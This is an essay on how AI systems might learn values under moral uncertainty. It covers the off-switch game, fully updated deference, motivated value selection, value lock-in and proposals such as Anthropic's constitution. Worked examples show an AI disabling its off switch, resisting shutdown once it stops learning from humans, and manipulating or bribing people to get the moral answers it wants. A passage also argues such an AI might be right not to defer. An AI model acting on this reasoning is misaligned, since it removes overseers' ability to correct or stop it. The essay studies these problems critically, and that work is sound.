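An agent can resist any change to its final goal and still learn a great deal about right and wrong. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose final goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The AI would want to read the description, because it needs to know what its goal requires to pursue it well, but it would stop anyone who tried to swap the envelope. Bostrom's point is that reading the description changes the AI's beliefs about its goal but not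 the goal itself. Until it had read the description, the AI would have little incentive to harm people, since it would think that harming them probably went against the values in the envelope.

How open an optimal agent is to moral argument depends on its final goal. A paperclip maximiser could reflect on ethics, as Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to do, but its conclusions would not change what it wanted. An AI that wanted to do whatever is right, or whatever humans would approve of after careful thought, would have reason to look for moral arguments and act on the good ones. An observer might think its values were changing, although its final goal had stayed the same.

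Petersen thinks people learn their final values in much this way. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Perhaps he acquired a new final goal, or perhaps he had always wanted to be happy and had been wrong about how. Petersen accepts either description, because he thinks a goal like happiness is so vague that working out what it involves counts as learning a final value.

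Petersen also discusses Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia who had an offer from Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives. Petersen imagines a simpler version with three. Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If they are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. People agonise over such choices because they think some weights would be better for them than others and don't know which. Petersen takes this as a sign that the separate objectives are parts of some further value that people are still working out.

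Petersen's design for an AI copies this structure. Developers would reward the AI for many simple signs of human happiness, such as smiles, laughter, what people say about their feelings, the results of brain scans and the absence of coercion. An AI rewarded only for smiles might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. One that had to balance all the signs might start to look for what usually causes them, which is happiness. Petersen claims only that this may work and admits that nobody knows the right mixture of rewards. Developers might not get a second attempt if they give a superintelligence the wrong one.

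### The value of waiting

Moral uncertainty means having less than full confidence in any one account of what is right. It gives an AI that wants to do right a reason to put off anything irreversible. Suppose the AI is considering two moral theories and gives the one it favours a probability of **p**. Acting on the true theory is worth 100, and acting on the false one is worth 0. If the AI acts on its favoured theory now and can't undo the result, it can expect 100p. If it waits until it has learned which theory is true, it gets 100 − c, where **c** is what it loses by waiting. Waiting is better if

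**c < 100(1 − p)**

At p = 0.7, the AI should wait if it loses less than 30 by doing so. At p = 0.95, it should wait only if it loses less than 5.

For example, the favoured theory might be a hedonistic utilitarianism that requires turning everyone into hedonium, while the other theory forbids killing. An AI that was 95 per cent sure of the utilitarian theory would still leave people alone while it investigated, as long as the delay lost less than 5 per cent of what was at stake.

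An AI with plans for the whole universe might lose very little by waiting. Matolcsi cited Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. At that rate, an AI that was 95 per cent sure could wait up to 250 million years, and one with a one-in-a-million doubt could wait up to 5,000 years. If the AI had rivals, though, it might lose nearly everything by waiting even a short time.

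The calculation assumes that the AI can measure both theories' values on one scale. Utilitarians add up pleasure and suffering, but someone who thinks killing is forbidden may not be adding up anything, so it is unclear how many units of pleasure should offset a killing. The answer makes a large difference. If killing everyone would be worth −1,000 rather than 0 under the theory that forbids it, an AI that is 95 per cent sure of the utilitarian theory expects only 45 from acting now. It should then wait if waiting loses less than 55. But with this reasoning, a theory that is almost certainly false can determine the decision if its stakes are high enough.

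The calculation also depends on inquiry finding the truth. If inquiry succeeds with probability s and otherwise teaches the AI nothing, waiting is better only if c is below 100s(1 − p). An AI that thought further inquiry was hopeless would set s at zero and act immediately. Overconfidence is dangerous for a similar reason. Even if inquiry is certain to succeed, an AI that is 95 per cent sure when the evidence justifies only 70 per cent will refuse to wait when it should, whenever the loss from waiting is between 5 and 30.

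An AI that waits doesn't have to give people any say in what it eventually decides.

### The off-switch game

People would be safer if the AI's doubts also led it to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model in which this happens. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without permission, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

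Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

- Acting without permission is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = **4**.
- Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = **8**.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human will stop it in exactly the cases where it would have done harm. With a perfect overseer, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting, whatever the probabilities and payoffs.

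Human overseers make mistakes, however. Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability **e**, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

**0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e**

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if e, the overseer's error rate, is below one third. An overseer who could only guess would be wrong half the time, so waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would serve the human better by ignoring the switch.

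The threshold also depends on how confident the robot is that the action is good. If that probability is q, the robot should wait only if e is below 2(1 − q)/(2 − q).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without permission | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Error rate below which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
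| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A growing gap in knowledge therefore weakens deference in two ways. The AI becomes more confident as it learns, so overseers have to be more reliable to be worth consulting. Overseers also probably become less reliable, because the AI's plans are harder for them to follow. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is very certain what a human wants and knows that the human is irrational. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of the game in which the human and the AI observe different things, which is closer to the situation people would face with a superintelligence. If only the AI can foresee that a new drug will cause harm in twenty years, a human can't veto the drug for that reason.

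The AI might be right not to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others on people who aren't perfectly rational. An agent that works out what such a person really prefers can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. Stopping a drunk friend from driving home is a familiar example. But people can't rely on an AI's judgment in this way unless they know that it has understood them correctly.

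The game also assumes that the AI already wants what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that nobody knows how to ensure this. A paperclip maximiser would disable the switch however reliably its overseer judged human welfare, because human welfare has no bearing on its goal.

### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The robot in the game waits because the human knows something it doesn't. According to *The Veto Variable*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that the robot might instead disable the switch, find out what people want, and only then decide what to do.

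Suppose the human errs 10 per cent of the time, so the robot's expected payoff from waiting is 6.8. If the robot could learn exactly what the human values from watching people or reading their writing, it could decide correctly every time and get 8. It would therefore prefer to disable the switch and study people, as long as studying them reduced its payoff by less than 1.2.

AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the AI has learned everything it can from humans, it has no more reason to defer to them, and it acts on its own conclusions. It may start resisting shutdown long before then, because if it expects that by next year it will understand human values better than people do, being switched off today would keep it from using that understanding.

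The AI might remain uncertain even after considering all the evidence, but this wouldn't make it defer. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that one kind of future would be better for people and 40 per cent sure that another would be, and knows that nothing it could observe would change these figures. It would then choose whatever does best on average. If people ran toward the off switch, it would learn nothing new, because it had already taken into account that they would.

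An AI that knew exactly what people valued, and wanted the same things, could do without their supervision. But it might misinterpret the evidence about their values from the start. For example, if its design led it to treat whatever people click on as what they value, it would become more certain of a mistaken view as it observed more clicks. When people saw the mistake and objected, the AI would already have expected the objection and would consider it a poor guide to what they really valued.

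Humans might always have something left to teach the AI, because they haven't finished working out what they value and the AI can't observe decisions they haven't made yet. This gives it a reason to keep consulting them as long as those decisions are hard to predict. But a superintelligence might predict many of those decisions, and it could also influence them.

An AI might also have reason to distrust its own confidence. Suppose it knows that one in ten AIs trained as it was ended up certain of a mistaken view of human values. It should then be at most 90 per cent sure of its own view, however convincing that view seems. In the off-switch game, a robot with this much confidence defers to any overseer who errs less than about 18 per cent of the time. But the AI could examine its own training and internal workings for further evidence, and it would eventually understand these better than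 humans did. If the examination reassured it, it would stop deferring.

The most promising reply is that deference doesn't have to depend on ignorance. A doctor may know which treatment her patient will choose, but she still has to ask him, because the choice is his. An AI that respected people's boundaries, as Carlsmith hopes a nice agent would, could leave decisions about their lives to them for the same reason, and learning more would not weaken that reason. But this respect would have to be one of the AI's own values, and making the AI uncertain would not be enough to produce it. The respect might also not extend to shutdown, since the AI could accept that people should decide how to live their own lives but deny that they should decide whether to turn it off.

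*Corrigibility Transformation* describes another method that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It changes any goal so that an agent with that goal accepts updates to it and shuts down on request. The method doesn't by itself ensure that the agent will keep people informed enough to know when to ask, or that shutting down will do no harm, so the original goal has to ensure both. A paperclip maximiser changed in this way might therefore shut down on request but have no reason to tell anyone that they should request it.

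### Steering the lesson

An AI that wants to learn about values may still prefer some lessons to others. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each view a probability of 50 per cent. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

Suppose an agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. It gives even odds to cakes being good and to deaths being good, and each good one is worth 1. If it doesn't ask which is good, it kills three people, because it expects the deaths to be worth 1.5 and the cake only 0.5. If it asks and thinks both answers are equally likely, it expects either one good cake or three good deaths, which average 2, so it asks. But if it can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it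 kills three people without asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would want to hear "cake" and would even give something up to make sure it got that answer.

The crudest way for an agent to avoid an unwelcome lesson is to refuse to ask. Armstrong points out that a more advanced agent could ask people who were likely to give the answers it wanted, or wait until they were tired. It could also use misleading examples, offer bribes, or take over the channel and answer its own questions. So a superintelligence could consult humans constantly without really learning from them. Petersen uses "thinkful wishing" for the temptation to adjust what one wants to what is easy to get, as when someone who can't reach the grapes decides that they were sour anyway.

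Armstrong's solution is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, nothing the agent does can change the average confidence it expects to have later in any set of values. Asking may move its confidence in cake from 50 per cent to either 0 or 100, but only if it thinks these results are equally likely. If it knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already be sure of cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

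It isn't enough for the rule to hold on average. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which, and it expects to hear that the right option is the one it can make only one of. Its expected confidence in cake is still 50 per cent, so it seems to obey the rule. But it would rather not hear the answer, since it would then have to make one of something instead of three. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

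He doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this rule, so he also describes one that simply doesn't mind having its goal replaced. When its goal changes from u to v, the agent's new score is

**v − (the v it expects after the change) + (the u it would have expected without the change)**

If an agent expected a score of 100 under its old goal and expects 30 under the new one, its expected score after the change is 30 − 30 + 100 = 100. It therefore gains nothing by preventing or causing the change.

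But an indifferent agent won't protect people's ability to correct it either. It might dismantle the correction mechanism because it needed the parts, or build other AIs that lacked one. It would also sacrifice anything it would value later for the slightest gain in what it values now. Even if it knew it would soon care about people, it might use up everything they needed before then.

### Designs for values that can change

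Several proposals try to avoid giving an AI a finished list of values. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested aiming it at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. This would keep today's moral mistakes from becoming permanent if people would recognise them on reflection. But the AI would do the reflecting for them, and they might not recognise the result as their own. A slightly different method of extrapolation might also give a different result. Once the AI had its answer, it would have no reason to keep consulting living people, so the problem of fully updated deference would return.

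In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic relies much more on continued human oversight. It asks Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, but also to give very high priority to not undermining that oversight during the current period of AI development. This is because training might have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing, including Claude. Claude may disagree and refuse to take part in what it considers wrong, but it shouldn't resist correction by illegitimate means such as deception or sabotage.

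Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. If training achieved that, Claude, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, would keep accepting correction after it had nothing left to learn from humans. But nobody can yet confirm that an AI would still act this way once it could safely refuse. The priority also applies only for a particular period, so someone will have to decide when that period ends.

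Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed statement of values can keep a highly capable AI aligned, because of three problems that make one another worse.

- **Facts don't settle values.** Records of what people choose don't show what they ought to choose.
- **Values conflict.** There may be no common scale on which to weigh liberty against mercy, for example. A constitution that asks an AI to be both helpful and harmless states such a conflict without resolving it.
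- **The AI changes the world its values were written for.** Developers might train an AI to get people's consent, meaning their explicit approval. Years later, people might approve things only because they had come to trust the AI like a friend. Its original idea of consent wouldn't distinguish this from a free choice.

Spizzirri thinks retraining the AI more often doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces one "dead snapshot" of human values with a newer one. Making the AI uncertain about what humans want doesn't solve it either. An AI that is unsure which utility function people have still assumes that they have one, and its design gives it no way to discover that they don't. Spizzirri thinks fixed values are often good enough for AIs that do limited tasks under supervision, but that more independent AIs would need an "open specification", meaning they would keep revising their aims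 and moral concepts through their dealings with people.

Spizzirri admits that such an AI could drift from human values or be manipulated, and that its values would be hard to check. But he thinks people could watch for these problems and correct them, as they do when a child's moral development goes wrong. The comparison is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because adults can correct children only while they are stronger and usually understand more. An open specification also needs a standard for telling improvement from drift. Without one, the AI has no reason to prefer one revision to another, but any such standard is its real final value. Spizzirri wants humanity's continuing moral debate to guide the AI, but an AI that could persuade almost anyone of anything could steer that debate.

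A more recent proposal would specify the conditions for moral inquiry rather than its conclusions. The AI would keep existing people alive and free from torture, and would preserve their power to influence the future. It would avoid closing off options permanently and would record every change to its moral views so that people could reverse a bad one. The proposal would bar anyone, including the AI, from dominating everyone else. Unlike an AI that followed extrapolated volition, this one would leave most of the moral thinking to people.

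Within these limits, the AI would follow a rule from statistics called the principle of maximum entropy, under which it would assume no more than the evidence supports. If it knew of three moral theories and had no evidence about them, it would give each a probability of one third. If it learned only that one theory was at least 50 per cent likely, it would give that theory 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. It would also be cautious about large losses, so it would reject a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of great happiness and a 49 per cent chance of mass torture.

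Humans would be safer under this design than under one that protected them only if the correct moral theory required it. An AI that became nearly certain of utilitarianism still couldn't turn them into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. But the protections are moral commitments too, and people would have to choose them before the moral inquiry was finished. It is also unclear what should count as evidence for a moral theory. A powerful AI might select evidence that supported its preferred conclusion, as Armstrong's agent would, so people would need independent ways to check what it had learned and from whom.

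### Permanent kindness and correctable mistakes

If an AI comes to care about people, they will want that care to last. Hinton hopes for a caring instinct that the AI would never want to remove. But whatever keeps good values from changing could also preserve bad ones. The result could be value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than humans'. They also warn that an AI's goals might be unstable as it developed or learned important new facts, so even good values might not last.

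Values locked into an AI could be kind and still be badly wrong. If its makers were wrong about which animals or digital minds can suffer, the AI might ignore the suffering of those they left out forever. If people in 1700 had built a superintelligence with the ordinary morality of their time, it might still be enforcing slavery.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the choice. Let **m** be the probability that the AI's values are mistaken to begin with. If people can still change them, let **r** be the probability that they fix a mistake, and **d** the probability that good values turn bad. Permanent values are good with probability 1 − m. Correctable values end up good with probability (1 − m)(1 − d) + mr. Correctable values are therefore better if

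**mr > (1 − m)d**

Suppose an AI whose values stay correctable has a 0.5 chance (r) of having mistaken values fixed and a 0.05 chance (d) of having good values corrupted. If its values have a 20 per cent chance of being mistaken, keeping them correctable raises the chance of a good result from 80 to 86 per cent. If they have only a 2 per cent chance of being mistaken, keeping them correctable lowers the chance of a good result from 98 to about 94 per cent.

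These figures are invented, but they suggest that people should be most reluctant to lock in an AI's values when they have little idea whether those values are right. People are in that position now, because they can't yet inspect an AI's goals. The case for correction may weaken later, partly because good values have more time to go wrong. A 1 per cent chance of losing them each century becomes a chance of about 63 per cent over a hundred centuries.

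The risk also depends on who can make the corrections. If a company or government could rewrite the AI's values whenever it liked, a few people could remove the AI's concern for everyone else. Requiring many people to agree would make this harder, but it would also make real mistakes slower to correct.

People could try to lock in only a few protections and leave everything else open. For example, the AI might permanently refuse to kill people or take away their say over the future, while it went on learning what was good for them. This is probably better than locking in a complete morality, but even a short list needs interpretation. Someone would have to decide whether a copy of a person's mind is a person, and whether people still have a say if the AI can predict and influence everything they will decide. If the AI answers these questions alone, it can change what the protections mean,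 but if humans answer them, it has to accept their answers even when it is sure they are wrong.

People would have to make the AI willing to have its values revised while they could still train it. Larger models already oppose changes to their values more than smaller ones do, and a superintelligence that opposed a change might be able to prevent it.
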